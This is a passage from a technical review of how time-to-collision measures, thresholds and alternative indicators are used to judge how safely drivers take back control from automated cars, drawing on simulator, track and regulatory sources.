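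Both groups could brake or steer, and Wiggerich does not state which path the TTC calculation assumed. The comparison between the groups still holds if the same rule applied to both. But one of the test's criteria requires each group's average minimum TTC to exceed 1 s, and the Level 2 group's average was above that by about a quarter of a second. Happee's two versions of TTC differ by six times that margin, so the choice of path could decide whether a car passes.

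None of these track studies reports obstacle clearance, although it may be possible to calculate it from the recordings. Pipkorn and colleagues logged the test car's distance to the balloon car and the test car's position relative to the centre of the road. Together with the balloon car's position and width, these measurements are nearly all the data needed to calculate clearance.

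## Deciding which values count as dangerous

Takeover studies use different limits to decide which minimum TTC values are too low. Happee and colleagues treated swerves with a minimum TTC below 1 s as critical. Wiggerich's test also uses 1 s, but as the lowest acceptable average for a group, and Wang and Zhou picked out takeovers below 2 s for safety review. The common limits come from older work on junctions, warning systems and automatic brakes. Much of that work measured TTC at the start of the avoiding action, while takeover studies report the lowest TTC.

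### The 1-second limit

Happee and colleagues cite three works for the 1 s limit, two of them from research on traffic conflicts, or near misses. One of these two, *The Swedish Traffic-Conflicts Technique* (Hydén and Linderholm, 1984), describes a method that researchers in Lund had been developing since 1973.

The current Swedish method uses speed as well as TTC and has no 1 s limit. According to the observer's manual, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), the observer estimates the TTC at the first evasive action and the speed of the road user who takes it. A chart converts these to a severity level, and levels above 26 count as serious. The same TTC is therefore more serious at a higher speed. Some related methods used a fixed TTC threshold. *How to assess traffic safety?* (2016), a set of lecture slides from the conflict researchers' association ICTCT,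 mentions a 1984 technique by Kulmala with a threshold of 1.5 s, also measured at the start of the evasive action.

The other source is van der Horst's *Time related measures for modelling risk in driver behaviour*, which used the minimum TTC itself to separate normal from critical encounters, based on conflict studies and experiments. Takeover researchers report the same quantity, so this is the better precedent for them.

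Neither line of research dealt with takeovers. Laureshyn and Várhelyi note that observers have mainly used the Swedish method in towns, and advise extra caution on rural roads. Their chart ends at 100 km/h, so it does not cover a takeover at 120 km/h.

### The ladder from 0.6 to 2.5 seconds

The *Handbook of Driver Assistance Systems* by Winner and colleagues (2016) gives a ladder of values, which Happee and colleagues summarise:

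| TTC | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| below about 0.6 s | a swerve can no longer avoid the collision | calculation |
| below 1 s | drivers cannot manage the swerve in practice | driver tests |
| below 1.6 s | a swerve is dangerous | driver tests |
| 2.5 s | drivers feel no danger | driver tests |

Happee and colleagues trace the last three values to Kodaka, Otabe and colleagues (2003), *Rear-End Collision Velocity Reduction System*, which describes a car that warns the driver and then brakes by itself. The designers had to time the automatic braking to avoid interfering with ordinary driving, so it makes sense to ask when drivers can still act and when they feel uneasy. Designers can use the values to decide when the car may intervene, and the values apply to the moment a manoeuvre begins.

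Sources also differ on how to interpret these TTC values. In *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, Lex (2015) gives the same first three values but says that drivers perceive anything above 1.6 s as harmless. The handbook does not classify values between 1.6 and 2.5 s, and many takeovers have a minimum TTC in that range.

The 0.6 s value also depends on how far the car has to move. With a sideways acceleration of 9.8 m/s², about the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road, a car moves 1.8 m in 0.6 s, roughly enough to clear another car directly ahead. Moving 2.75 m, as in the scenario of Happee and colleagues, takes 0.75 s at the same acceleration.

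### Last-second steering

The values of 4 s and 2.7 s come from track tests in which drivers changed lane to pass a slower vehicle. They began to steer at about 4 s when told to wait until the last second they normally would, and at about 2.7 s when told to wait until the last second they possibly could. Smith, Glassco and colleagues (2003) used these tests in *Feasibility of Modeling Lane-Change Performance* to estimate boundaries between four driving states: low risk, conflict, near crash and crash imminent. Each state corresponds to a type of crash-avoidance technology, from systems that advise the driver to systems that reduce injuries in an unavoidable crash. The paper also compares the track results with recordings from ordinary roads.

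These drivers were watching the road and chose to wait, so their late start reflects their judgement of the situation. A driver who has just looked up from a screen, however, may start at 2.7 s because they had no chance to start earlier.

Ordinary drivers also start steering fairly late. Happee and colleagues cite an analysis of overtaking on real roads in which the median TTC when drivers began to steer was about 3 s, at 75 km/h. That analysis used each driver's lowest value over several overtakes, so it overstates how late drivers usually start.

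Warning systems need longer TTC thresholds because the driver needs time to react. Van der Horst and Hogema (1994), in *Time-to-Collision and Collision Avoidance Systems*, considered 4.5 to 5 s the most suitable range, based partly on studies of driving in fog. If researchers used that range to judge minimum TTC, nearly every takeover in the Munich experiments would count as dangerous.

### Converting a starting value into a minimum

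The ladder and the last-second values describe TTC when the driver starts to steer. Minimum TTC comes later and is lower. Subtracting the time the car needs to leave the blocked lane from the TTC at the start of steering makes the two comparable.

For the track drivers, take the sideways accelerations from the previous section, 1.4 m/s² for a normal pass and 2.5 m/s² for a hard one. Assume that they held their speed and moved over in the same way as the driver in that section's lane-change example. Then:

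- normal pass: 4.0 s − 2.1 s = a lane-position TTC of 1.9 s
- hard pass: 2.7 s − 1.6 s = a lane-position TTC of 1.1 s

In the simulator, drivers coming from the screen task had an average minimum TTC of 1.94 s, about what alert drivers would have scored when passing as late as they normally do. The comparison is rough because many of the simulator drivers also braked and the average includes some collisions. But applying the 2.7 s value directly to minimum TTC would classify the average takeover as an emergency, while after the conversion it looks like an ordinary late pass.

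### Why one limit cannot fit all speeds

Required deceleration is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so the braking needed at a limit of 1.5 s increases with speed. A driver approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h with 1.5 s left must decelerate at 4.6 m/s², which is firm braking. At 120 km/h the driver needs 11.1 m/s², and on most roads would crash unless there was room to swerve.

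Turning the formula round gives the latest TTC at which braking still works:

latest TTC for braking = closing speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

It grows in proportion to the closing speed. The limit for steering does not, because moving sideways takes the same time at any speed. If the car has to move a distance y with a constant sideways acceleration, then

latest TTC for steering = √(2 × y ÷ sideways acceleration)

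Moving 2.75 m sideways while accelerating at 6 m/s² takes √(5.5 ÷ 6) = 0.96 s. The car only just clears the obstacle and is still moving sideways fast. A lane change that ends in the middle of the next lane has to start slightly earlier, at a time-to-collision of 1.03 s.

| Closing speed | Braking needed at a TTC of 1.5 s | Latest TTC for braking at 8 m/s² | Latest TTC for steering at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
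| 30 km/h | 2.8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.96 s |
| 50 km/h | 4.6 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.96 s |
| 80 km/h | 7.4 m/s² | 1.4 s | 0.96 s |
| 120 km/h | 11.1 m/s² | 2.1 s | 0.96 s |

The braking and steering limits are equal at a closing speed of 2 × 8 × 0.96 ≈ 15 m/s, or about 55 km/h. Below that speed, a driver can leave braking later than steering, and above it the reverse is true. At 120 km/h towards a stationary obstacle, the last point to start braking is 69 m away and the last point to start steering is 32 m away. Over the 37 m in between, the driver can avoid the crash only by swerving, which requires a free lane.

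The braking limit depends on the closing speed, which on a motorway is often much lower than the speed of the car. A driver doing 120 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h can still avoid a collision by braking at a TTC of 0.7 s, provided the lorry does not slow down. A TTC of 1.5 s is therefore more than twice the braking limit behind the lorry, but well below the limit when approaching a parked car at the same speed.

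Less grip raises both limits. Lex, citing Winner, says that braking times are inversely proportional to the friction between tyre and road, so at a friction of 0.2, typical of ice or packed snow, they are five times as long as on a dry road. Steering times are inversely proportional to the square root of friction, so they are about 2.2 times as long. At 120 km/h, the latest TTC for braking rises from 2.1 s to 10.4 s, longer than the whole 7-second time budget in the Munich experiments. The latest TTC for steering rises to only 2.1 s. On such a road, at closing speeds above about 25 km/h, a driver can still avoid a collision by steering after it is too late to brake.

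None of these limits includes the driver's reaction time, and each second before the driver acts takes a second off the TTC. With the average takeover time of 2.72 s from the research mentioned earlier, a driver at 120 km/h would need a TTC of 4.8 s at the takeover request to stop in time on a dry road. Drivers who take over more slowly would need more.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have written a limit that grows with closing speed into Regulation 157, the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. It covers a slower vehicle that moves into the lane ahead of the automated car. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking,

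TTC > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first part is the latest TTC for braking at 6 m/s². The extra 0.35 s presumably gives the brakes time to take hold. The formula gives:

- closing at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s): 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 s, a gap of 4.5 m
- closing at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s): 1.39 + 0.35 = 1.74 s, a gap of 29 m

The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before it reached that point. If the TTC is shorter, the system must still reduce the risk, but the regulation does not require it to prevent the crash. GlobalAutoRegs's summaries of later amendments, including one due for a vote in March 2027, mention no change to the rule.

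The rule applies to the automation, not the driver. It assumes a system that watches the road constantly and can brake almost at once, which is not true of a person who has just looked up. A driver who takes over during a cut-in can do everything right and still fall below the limit.

The regulation's standard is modest even for automation. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, simulated many cut-ins with a car that did only what the regulation requires. It collided in 14.9% of cases at speeds up to 60 km/h and 20.8% at 70 to 130 km/h. Those percentages depend on the cases simulated, which included vehicles cutting in from right alongside. But other driver models collided less often in the same cases, and the researchers think even a simple real system could do better than the regulation requires.

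The regulation also sets a limit for traffic behind. When the automated car makes an ordinary lane change, a vehicle approaching in the new lane should be able to stay at least one second's travel behind it without braking harder than 3 m/s², if it starts braking 0.4 s into the manoeuvre. Section 3 described a driver who moved over at 80 km/h, 30 m in front of a car doing 130 km/h, which left a TTC of 2.2 s. Under this rule, an automated car would need a gap of about 60 m, or a TTC of 4.3 s.

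An annex to the same regulation describes a model of a "competent and careful" driver, which helps authorities decide which crashes a person could have prevented. The model brakes only once TTC falls below a fixed limit of 2 s. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested it on 38 real cut-ins in which the driver had narrowly avoided a crash. The model braked later than the driver in 27 cases and crashed in three of them, and in four cases it never braked. Part of the delay may come from its fixed reaction time, but Olleja et al. also criticise the model for ignoring how urgent the situation is. They found no explanation in the regulation for the values it uses. A second model in the annex, which brakes gently before a situation becomes urgent, avoided every crash but mostly braked much earlier than the real drivers.

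### Does a low TTC predict crashes?

The best evidence comes from the Swedish method. LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, reports that large datasets have repeatedly shown a strong correlation between serious conflicts and police-reported accidents. In their manual, Laureshyn and Várhelyi say that observers can convert serious conflicts into an expected number of accidents with reasonable accuracy, but elsewhere in it they call the conversion "not very accurate". *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents*, an earlier Swedish study of 50 intersections in Malmö, may explain part of the problem. It found that the relation between conflicts and accidents depended mainly on the kind of road user and the typical speed. A single conversion rate therefore does not work everywhere, for much the same reason that a single TTC limit does not work at every speed.

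This evidence supports a measure that combines TTC at the first action with speed, but it does not validate minimum TTC alone, and certainly not a 1 s limit.

Crash records show that many drivers who crashed had braked late. In *Method for Estimating Time to Collision at Braking*, Kusano and Gabler (2011) used data from cars that had hit a stopped vehicle from behind. Braking began at an average TTC of 1.1 to 1.4 s, and the average deceleration was about 5.1 m/s². A car that starts braking at that TTC and deceleration stops in time only if it was travelling below about 40 to 50 km/h. Because the sample contains only crashes, judging how dangerous a TTC of 1.2 s is would also require knowing how many drivers braked at 1.2 s and stopped in time.

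Most dangerous encounters do not end in a crash. Olleja and colleagues started with 685 dangerous cut-ins from a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving, and only three were crashes. In the simulator data of Happee and colleagues, more than nine in ten swerves with a lane-position TTC under 1 s ended without a collision.

Extreme-value statistics offers a way to estimate crash risk when there are few or no crashes. The analyst looks at the lowest TTC values, fits a curve to how quickly they become rarer towards zero, and reads off how often the curve reaches zero. In the simplest version, an exponential curve, the share of near misses that end in a crash is

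e^(−limit ÷ average shortfall)

where the shortfall is how far each near miss falls below the limit. With a limit of 1.5 s and near misses that average 1.20 s, the average shortfall is 0.30 s and the share is e^(−5), about one in 150. If the near misses average 1.15 s, the share is about one in 73. A change of 0.05 s in the average doubles the estimated crash risk, and takeover studies that define the colliding path differently can get minimum TTCs that differ by 1.5 s.

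The method also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same pattern as near misses. A curve fitted to swerves at speed would not predict the two Munich collisions that followed a safe stop. Happee and colleagues recommend using road data to establish how accident risk depends on TTC in evasive manoeuvres before using simulator results to predict crashes.

### Using these limits for takeovers

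The physical limits on braking and steering are the same after a handover as in manual driving, because tyre grip does not depend on who was driving. For a stationary obstacle, a researcher can calculate the smallest TTC at which braking or steering could still avoid it, given the actual speed and grip, and compare both values with the TTC when the driver first acted. A driver who first acts at 1.8 s at 120 km/h can no longer stop in time on a dry road and needs a free lane to avoid the obstacle. At 50 km/h, 1.8 s is enough to stop with ordinary braking.

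Limits from driver tests carry over less well to takeovers, because the drivers in those tests were alert and knew what lay ahead. But Happee and colleagues found that drivers coming out of automation braked and steered in much the same ways as manual drivers, only later. So the 4 s and 2.7 s values may still be a fair guide to how hard the manoeuvre is, but not to whether the driver had checked the next lane.

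The 1 s limit can be justified for takeovers without relying on junctions. A driver who swerves at a steady speed could have started the same swerve later by the lane-position TTC and still just avoided a collision. In the 2014 Munich experiment, drivers coming out of automation first acted after 2.4 s on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 s. A driver who cleared the lane with less than 1 s to spare would therefore have crashed by acting 1 s later, a normal variation in that group. Traffic and practice account for part of the spread. The reasoning fails for drivers who brake hard, because their minimum TTC can be low during a safe stop.

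A fixed limit is also good enough for comparing groups who met the same obstacle at the same speed. Happee and colleagues found lane-position TTCs below 1 s more often after automation than in manual driving (p = 0.02), and that comparison holds even if danger does not begin at exactly 1 s. A fixed limit would not work for comparing a study at 120 km/h with one at 60 km/h. This evidence also provides no validated way to convert the share of takeovers below 1 s into a number of crashes on the road.

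## Separating a hard situation from a poor response

A researcher can use a TTC limit to decide that a takeover came close to a crash, but not to explain why. A minimum TTC of 0.8 s may result from a driver who had plenty of time and wasted it, or from one who responded well to a request that came too late. Anyone judging the driver, or the system that issued the request, has to tell these two cases apart.

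### How much the time budget settles in advance

TTC starts at the time budget and falls until the driver acts, so the minimum TTC cannot exceed the time budget minus the takeover time, however well the driver then steers or brakes.

Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, a doctoral thesis, fitted equations to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments, including the one from 2013. For a 28-year-old driver on the second takeover, in the right-hand lane of an empty road, the equation for takeover time gives about 1.8 s with a 5-second budget and 2.4 s with 7 seconds. Suppose both drivers then hold their speed and make the lane change from the steering example, in which the front of the car reaches the new lane after 1.8 s:

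| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First action after | 1.8 s | 2.4 s |
| TTC at first action | 3.2 s | 4.6 s |
| Lane-position TTC | 1.4 s | 2.8 s |

The second driver reacted more slowly and steered in exactly the same way, but scored twice as high. That driver could have waited another 1.4 s and still matched the first driver's score. Dividing each score by the time budget still leaves a gap, with 0.28 for the first driver and 0.40 for the second.

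The real head start may be smaller than the 1.3 s the equation gives. In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers first steered after 2.27 s on average with the shorter budget and after 3.65 s with the longer one. That left them 2.7 s and 3.4 s, a difference of about 0.6 s. The two differences are not strictly comparable because the equation counts whichever came first, braking or steering. By either one, drivers with the longer budget were ahead before they had turned the wheel.

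### Predicting the score from the situation

Gold's thesis also has equations for minimum TTC, which estimate what a given situation usually produces. They use the time budget, the traffic, the number of takeovers the driver has already met, the lane, the driver's task and the driver's age. For drivers who did not brake, the largest effects are:

- each extra second of time budget adds 0.70 s
- going from empty neighbouring lanes to 20 vehicles per kilometre takes off 1.3 s
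- each doubling of the number of takeovers experienced adds 0.36 s

The first figure fits the table above. According to the equation for takeover time, an extra second of budget delays the first action by 0.33 s, which leaves 0.67 s more for the manoeuvre. A shorter budget therefore seems to lower minimum TTC mainly by leaving drivers less time to manoeuvre, even if they steer no worse. The match is rough because the takeover times include drivers who braked.

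With such an equation, a researcher can compare a driver's score with what is normal for the situation. Other things being equal, a driver who scores 1.2 s with a 5-second budget did about as well as one who scores 2.6 s with 7 seconds. But the equation is typically off by about 0.9 s, so a single driver who scores half a second below the prediction has not clearly done badly.

Gold needed separate equations for drivers who braked and drivers who did not, because the braking drivers behaved so differently from one another. Some pressed the pedal lightly as soon as they heard the request, while others made an emergency stop after deciding that they could not change lane. Averaging the two gives a moderate level of braking that few drivers chose. The equation for drivers who did not brake explained 73% of the variation in minimum TTC, and the one for drivers who braked explained only 44%.

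The minimum TTC of a driver who brakes to a stop doesn't have to depend on the time budget. In the equation for braking drivers, an extra second of budget adds only 0.51 s to the minimum TTC.

Analyzing drivers who braked separately from those who didn't can hide a poor response, because braking is itself part of the response. A driver who panics and brakes on an empty road is compared only with other drivers who braked. The time budget also affects which group a driver ends up in. By Gold's estimate, each extra second more than halves the odds that a driver brakes, so a study that compares time budgets only among drivers who braked would leave out one of the main benefits of a longer budget.

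The thesis also gives a rough idea of how much minimum TTC depends on the driver. One equation covering the circumstances of the takeover and the driver's age and practice explained 51% of the variation across all 753 takeovers. Allowing each of the 203 drivers a personal offset raised this to 73%, so lasting differences between drivers accounted for about another fifth. These shares apply to the situations tested, with time budgets between 5 and 7.8 s, and a wider range would increase the share due to circumstances. The personal offsets are also uncertain, because each driver contributed fewer than four takeovers on average.

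Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, tested models built on the same 753 takeovers against 729 more from five other experiments, most of them run by unrelated teams. The models predicted takeover time, minimum TTC and crash probability accurately, and braking moderately well. Time budget, traffic and practice mattered most.

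But in all the takeovers behind the equations, drivers were travelling at 120 km/h towards stationary vehicles blocking their lane, and every driver had already experienced at least one takeover in the simulator. The equations are likely to overestimate how well someone handles their first takeover on a real road, and they do not apply to a braking car ahead. Contrary to Gold's expectations, minimum TTC was slightly higher with tasks that should have been more demanding.

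### Comparing drivers with a computed manoeuvre

Another approach is to compute a good manoeuvre for the same situation and compare the driver's manoeuvre with it. Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues (2020), in *Takeover Quality*, argue that the usual measures may be impossible to interpret without such a reference. For example, hard steering usually counts as poor quality, but it may be the right response to a late takeover request.

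The analysis covered 25 Porsche employees who drove in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 130 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver watched a comedy series on the centre screen. Six times per driver, roadworks blocked the right-hand lane and the car requested a takeover. The time budget was 5, 7 or 20 seconds, and each driver had each budget once in light traffic and once in medium traffic. In medium traffic, a car doing 140 km/h was close behind in the left-hand lane at the moment of the request, so changing lane immediately was unsafe. The order of the six takeovers varied between drivers.

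The reference came from a trajectory planner, a program developed at Volkswagen for steering automated cars. At each step it generates many possible manoeuvres, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, gives each a score and selects the highest-scoring one. The score rises with progress along the road and distance from other objects, and falls with acceleration, jerk and steering. The researchers set how far ahead the planner looked to match each time budget, so it had no more warning than the drivers.

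With 5 seconds to take over, minimum TTC was often below 1 s. Two drivers hit the roadworks and three left the road in medium traffic, and three left the road in light traffic. Nobody crashed or left the road with 7 or 20 seconds. In the urgent scenarios, drivers steered much more sharply than the planner, so a smoother manoeuvre was physically possible.

With 20 seconds, minimum TTC oddly ranked the planner below most drivers, because the planner changed lane fairly late. The drivers' values varied widely. Nobody was in a hurry, and the differences seem to reflect when each person preferred to move over. A driver who changes lane 10 s before the roadworks has a minimum TTC several seconds higher than one who does so 5 s before, but is not meaningfully safer.

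Comparing drivers with the planner puts drivers at a disadvantage, because the planner had complete information from the moment of the request, whereas drivers needed about 0.9 s to look at the road and about 2.5 s to look in the mirror. The gap between a driver's performance and the planner's therefore includes the time that anyone needs to find out what is happening. Doubek and colleagues doubt that even trained drivers would match the planner in the urgent scenarios. A fairer comparison, which they did not test, would start the planner a second or two after the request.

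The reference manoeuvre also depends on the weights chosen for the score. Volkswagen derived them from manual driving, but a higher weight on progress and a lower one on comfort would have produced a more aggressive reference. Doubek and colleagues state that they do not claim the planner's manoeuvres are optimal. Some of the drivers' sharp steering may also have come from the simulator, since several drivers said its motion felt unrealistic. The method is more convincing for identifying which kind of manoeuvre suited a situation than for grading a driver by the distance from one computed path.

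### Danger to the car in the next lane

The most useful result came from the scenario with 7 seconds and medium traffic. The planner braked at about 4 m/s², let the faster car pass and then changed lane. Some drivers changed lane at once and hardly braked. Their minimum TTC was high and their deceleration was low, which usually count as signs of a good takeover, but they forced the car in the left-hand lane into an emergency stop.

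Braking was necessary because of the distance the faster car had to gain to get clear ahead. If its front was 10 m behind the driver's rear bumper and both cars were 5 m long, that distance was 20 m.

- If the driver holds 130 km/h, the other car gains 2.8 m each second and needs 7.2 s, longer than the whole time budget.
- If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², the other car needs only 2.5 s.

Braking at 8 m/s² would have cleared the way sooner, but with more discomfort and more risk from any traffic behind. The best deceleration in this scenario was between the lowest and the highest, so a measure that scores less braking as better will rank the drivers wrongly.

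Reporting TTC to the car behind as a separate number would not necessarily show that the driver had cut in too closely. If the driver moved over at 130 km/h, 10 m in front of a car doing 140 km/h, that TTC would be 3.6 s, which looks harmless, but the other driver's time headway would be only 0.26 s.

The result also depends on how the researchers program the other cars. In Doubek's simulator, the car in the next lane could make an emergency stop. In Gold's experiments, the surrounding traffic did not anticipate a lane change, and a collision with it counted as a TTC of zero. A careless lane change that scored zero in Gold's experiments could therefore score well in Doubek's simulator. Recording how hard other vehicles had to brake would reduce the problem, provided the simulated drivers brake realistically.

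### Judging the response from the moment it began

A third way to separate a poor response from a hard situation is to measure how critical the situation was when the driver began to act and check whether the action matched it. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) did this with 75 drivers in the Leeds simulator.

The car drove itself at 70 mph in the middle lane of a motorway. For 100 seconds before each event, one group of drivers had a clear view, another had a clear view and a memory task, and the other three had a grey filter over the road scene, one of them with quiz questions on top. Then any filter cleared and a yellow symbol flashed to prompt drivers to check the road and take over if they thought it necessary. In two of the six events, the car ahead began braking at 5 m/s² three seconds later.

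Louw and colleagues timed two events that other studies often treat as one. The first, which they call takeover time, was when the driver switched the automation off. The second was when the driver began a clear braking or steering manoeuvre to avoid the car ahead, which is closer to what the Munich studies mean by takeover time. The groups that saw less of the road switched off later, averaging 4.5 s behind the opaque filter without a task, compared with 3.7 s with a clear view. But all five groups began avoiding the car at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 s. The researchers conclude that a fast switch-off is a poor guide to when or how well a driver avoids a crash.

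The experiment's design explains part of this result. There was nothing to avoid until the car ahead braked, three seconds after the symbol appeared, so a driver who took over after two seconds still had to wait. In the Munich experiments the obstacle appeared together with the request, so a slow start used up time the driver needed. With 15 drivers in each group, the Leeds experiment could also have missed a small difference.

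Louw and colleagues analysed 124 critical events, 16 of which ended in a collision. In all 16, the driver began to act only after TTC had fallen below about 3.3 s (an inverse TTC of 0.3 per second). The time drivers took to switch off the automation did not predict whether they crashed.

A TTC of 3.3 s overstated the time available because the car ahead was still braking. Suppose it had been braking for two seconds while the driver behind held 70 mph (113 km/h). The closing speed is then 10 m/s, and an inverse TTC of 0.3 means a gap of 33 m. If the car ahead keeps braking at the same rate and the driver behind holds speed, they collide in 2.2 s. The car ahead needs another 45 m to stop, so the driver behind has 79 m to stop, which takes about 6 m/s² applied immediately. After a one-second delay, braking alone would not prevent a collision.

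Other drivers who also began to act after inverse TTC passed 0.3 per second steered and avoided the crash, whereas all the drivers who crashed had only braked. All 16 collisions happened in the first of the two critical events, so drivers may have learned from it that steering worked. The 0.3 value is therefore better read as the point at which braking was no longer enough in this scenario than as a general limit. At 50 km/h, a driver approaching a stationary obstacle at the same TTC needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

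Drivers also pressed the pedal or turned the wheel faster when inverse TTC was higher at the start of their manoeuvre, much as people do in manual driving. So a violent manoeuvre can be a proportionate response to a bad situation. Louw and colleagues therefore use "quality" to mean how well the response fits the situation. To judge a single driver, a researcher could plot response speed against inverse TTC at the first action for the whole group and see whether that driver is far from the general pattern.

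This method still depends on which takeovers the researchers keep. Louw and colleagues excluded 26 of the 150 events, mostly because they could not identify a clear response. The excluded events include some of the poorest responses in the experiment. In 11 of them, the driver steered while braking so hard that the car skidded and the steering had no effect, and in one the driver did not respond at all.

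### When the request comes before the danger

A time budget can include time when the driver cannot yet see the hazard. In the test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers received a takeover request either 18 s or 9 s before they would reach a balloon car. Both requests came before the lead car swerved away and revealed it. Participants were assigned at random, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the timing of the request rather than to driver skill.

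Drivers in both groups took about the same time to get ready. They put a hand on the wheel after 2.7 s on average, and switched the automation off after 4.4 s with the late request and 5.0 s with the early one. Based on a review of earlier studies, we would expect a difference of about 2.4 s for nine extra seconds of time budget. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers in those studies responded to the visible danger, and waited longer when it was further off, whereas their own drivers responded to the request.

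The extra time let drivers look around. The balloon car was briefly visible about 11 s ahead, as the test car came over a crest. Twelve of the 16 drivers with the early request noticed it then, compared with six of the 17 with the late request, most of whom were presumably still busy with something else. Drivers with the early request also slowed slightly, which probably helped them start steering earlier.

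The early request helped three people in particular. Each took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation, two of them because their first button press failed. The third had both feet up on the seat and had to put away a phone and a notebook. With the late request, they would probably have reacted too late or crashed. A study that used only the early request would have recorded three safe takeovers.

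Minimum TTC would have looked alarming for all drivers in this experiment. If the car had to move 2.75 m sideways, as in the Munich simulator, the move would have taken at least 1.5 s with the late request, 1.6 s for drivers using cruise control and 1.9 s with the early request, even if drivers had kept up their peak sideways acceleration throughout. Subtracting these times from the TTC when drivers began to steer gives a lane-position TTC of at most 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 s. The cruise-control drivers had been steering all along, and nobody came close to hitting the balloon car. Their values are low because the obstacle appeared 3 s ahead. To interpret a minimum TTC, readers therefore need to know both when the request came and when the driver could first see the hazard.

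### How critical the takeover felt

Drivers can also rate how critical a situation was. In *Assessing subjective criticality of take-over situations* (Roche, 2021), 25 people in a driving simulator went through five takeovers with different TTCs at the request, then the same five again. They rated the first five on one scale and the repeats on another. Ratings on both scales correlated strongly with the TTC at the request.

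The ratings therefore give researchers a second way to check how hard a situation was, which helps when two studies use different scenarios. Drivers in the experiment by Doubek and colleagues also rated the takeovers with 5 seconds and medium traffic as the most critical. But a strong correlation between the ratings and the starting TTC does not show that drivers notice when they have handled a takeover badly. A driver who reacts slowly and narrowly misses the obstacle may blame the situation. Someone other than the driver, such as an expert who rates a video of the takeover, therefore needs to judge the response.

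In Roche's experiment, practice did not change takeover times or steering, but drivers braked less. Roche takes this as a sign of safer behaviour, which it may be if the earlier braking was unnecessary. But braking less is only safer when the next lane is free, and some drivers in Doubek's experiment hardly braked in front of the faster car.

### Comparing groups in one scenario

Minimum TTC is still useful for comparing groups that meet the same scenario. If the obstacle, speed, time budget and traffic are the same, any difference between the groups' averages must come from the drivers, from whatever the researchers varied, or from chance. The comparison of manual and automated driving by Happee and colleagues mostly works this way, and it showed the effect of automation without a trajectory planner.

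However, the scenario has to be the same in practice as well as on paper. In the 2013 experiment, one of the five manual drivers in the 5-second group began to act 3.7 s before the lead car moved aside to reveal the crash. The group's average reaction time was 0.24 s with this driver and 1.23 s without. Pipkorn and colleagues used cruise control instead of fully manual driving for their comparison group, so that everyone would approach the balloon car at the same distance behind the lead car.

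Practice can make a scenario easier for one group than another. All the collisions in the experiment by Louw and colleagues happened in the first critical event, and most involved people who had not yet done the manual drive, which contained similar events. Researchers who test several conditions on the same drivers therefore need to vary the order or compare only each driver's first takeover.

The positions of surrounding cars matter even when traffic density is constant, because a car beside the driver and a car 50 m back require different manoeuvres. If neighbouring cars have to brake for some drivers in only one group, that group may have a higher minimum TTC because its drivers shifted the danger to those cars. Keeping the next lane empty avoids this problem but also removes the need to check the mirror.

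Averages from different kinds of scenario should not be pooled. In a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, *Compilation of suitable safety indicators for the evaluation of Human-Machine Interaction*, Yan, Pichen and colleagues (2024) combined 38 papers and found that takeover time, takeover quality and workload all differed between static and dynamic situations.

Even in one scenario, drivers vary a lot, so the groups have to be large enough. Gold's single equation for all takeovers was off by about 1.1 s on a typical one. If drivers within a group vary by that much, a common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference gives

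drivers per group ≈ 16 × (1.1 ÷ difference in seconds)²

Detecting a 1 s difference in average minimum TTC takes about 19 drivers per group if each contributes one takeover, and detecting a 0.5 s difference takes about 77. Many simulator studies have 10 to 20 drivers per group, which is enough to detect the effect of dense traffic but not the effect of a slightly better warning sound.

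## Choosing the other measures to report

Minimum TTC measures how close the car came to one object, so it can rank drivers wrongly when the danger comes from something else. In an invented example, three drivers approach the same blocked lane at 120 km/h, and each gets the takeover request 7 seconds before reaching it. Only Driver C has other traffic nearby.

- Driver A stays in the lane, brakes at 5 m/s² and halts 5 m short of the obstacle.
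- Driver B swerves late without braking. The car is wholly in the next lane only 20 m before the obstacle, and passes it with 0.3 m to spare.
- Driver C changes lane almost at once, also without braking, and is in the next lane 120 m before the obstacle. An overtaking car doing 150 km/h is then 10 m behind and has to brake hard.

| | Minimum TTC | Required deceleration when braking began | Obstacle clearance | Hardest braking by another driver |
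|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 1.4 s | 4.8 m/s² | did not pass | none |
| Driver B | 0.6 s | did not brake | 0.3 m | none |
| Driver C | 3.6 s | did not brake | 0.75 m | 6.0 m/s² |

By minimum TTC, C is by far the safest of the three.

Driver A's time-to-collision of 1.4 s comes from the last few metres of a controlled stop. Required deceleration gives a better idea of the risk. Driver A needed 4.8 m/s², while a car on a dry road can manage about 8 m/s², so the driver could have started braking 46 m later and still stopped in time. On a wet road where the tyres allowed only 5 m/s², the same stop would have left almost no spare braking capacity.

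Driver B's TTC is already alarmingly short, but a driver who swerved just as late and reached the middle of the next lane, 0.75 m clear of the obstacle, would have the same TTC. Obstacle clearance distinguishes the two. B had only about 0.3 m of clearance, and at 120 km/h a heading error of half a degree moves a car that far sideways in one second.

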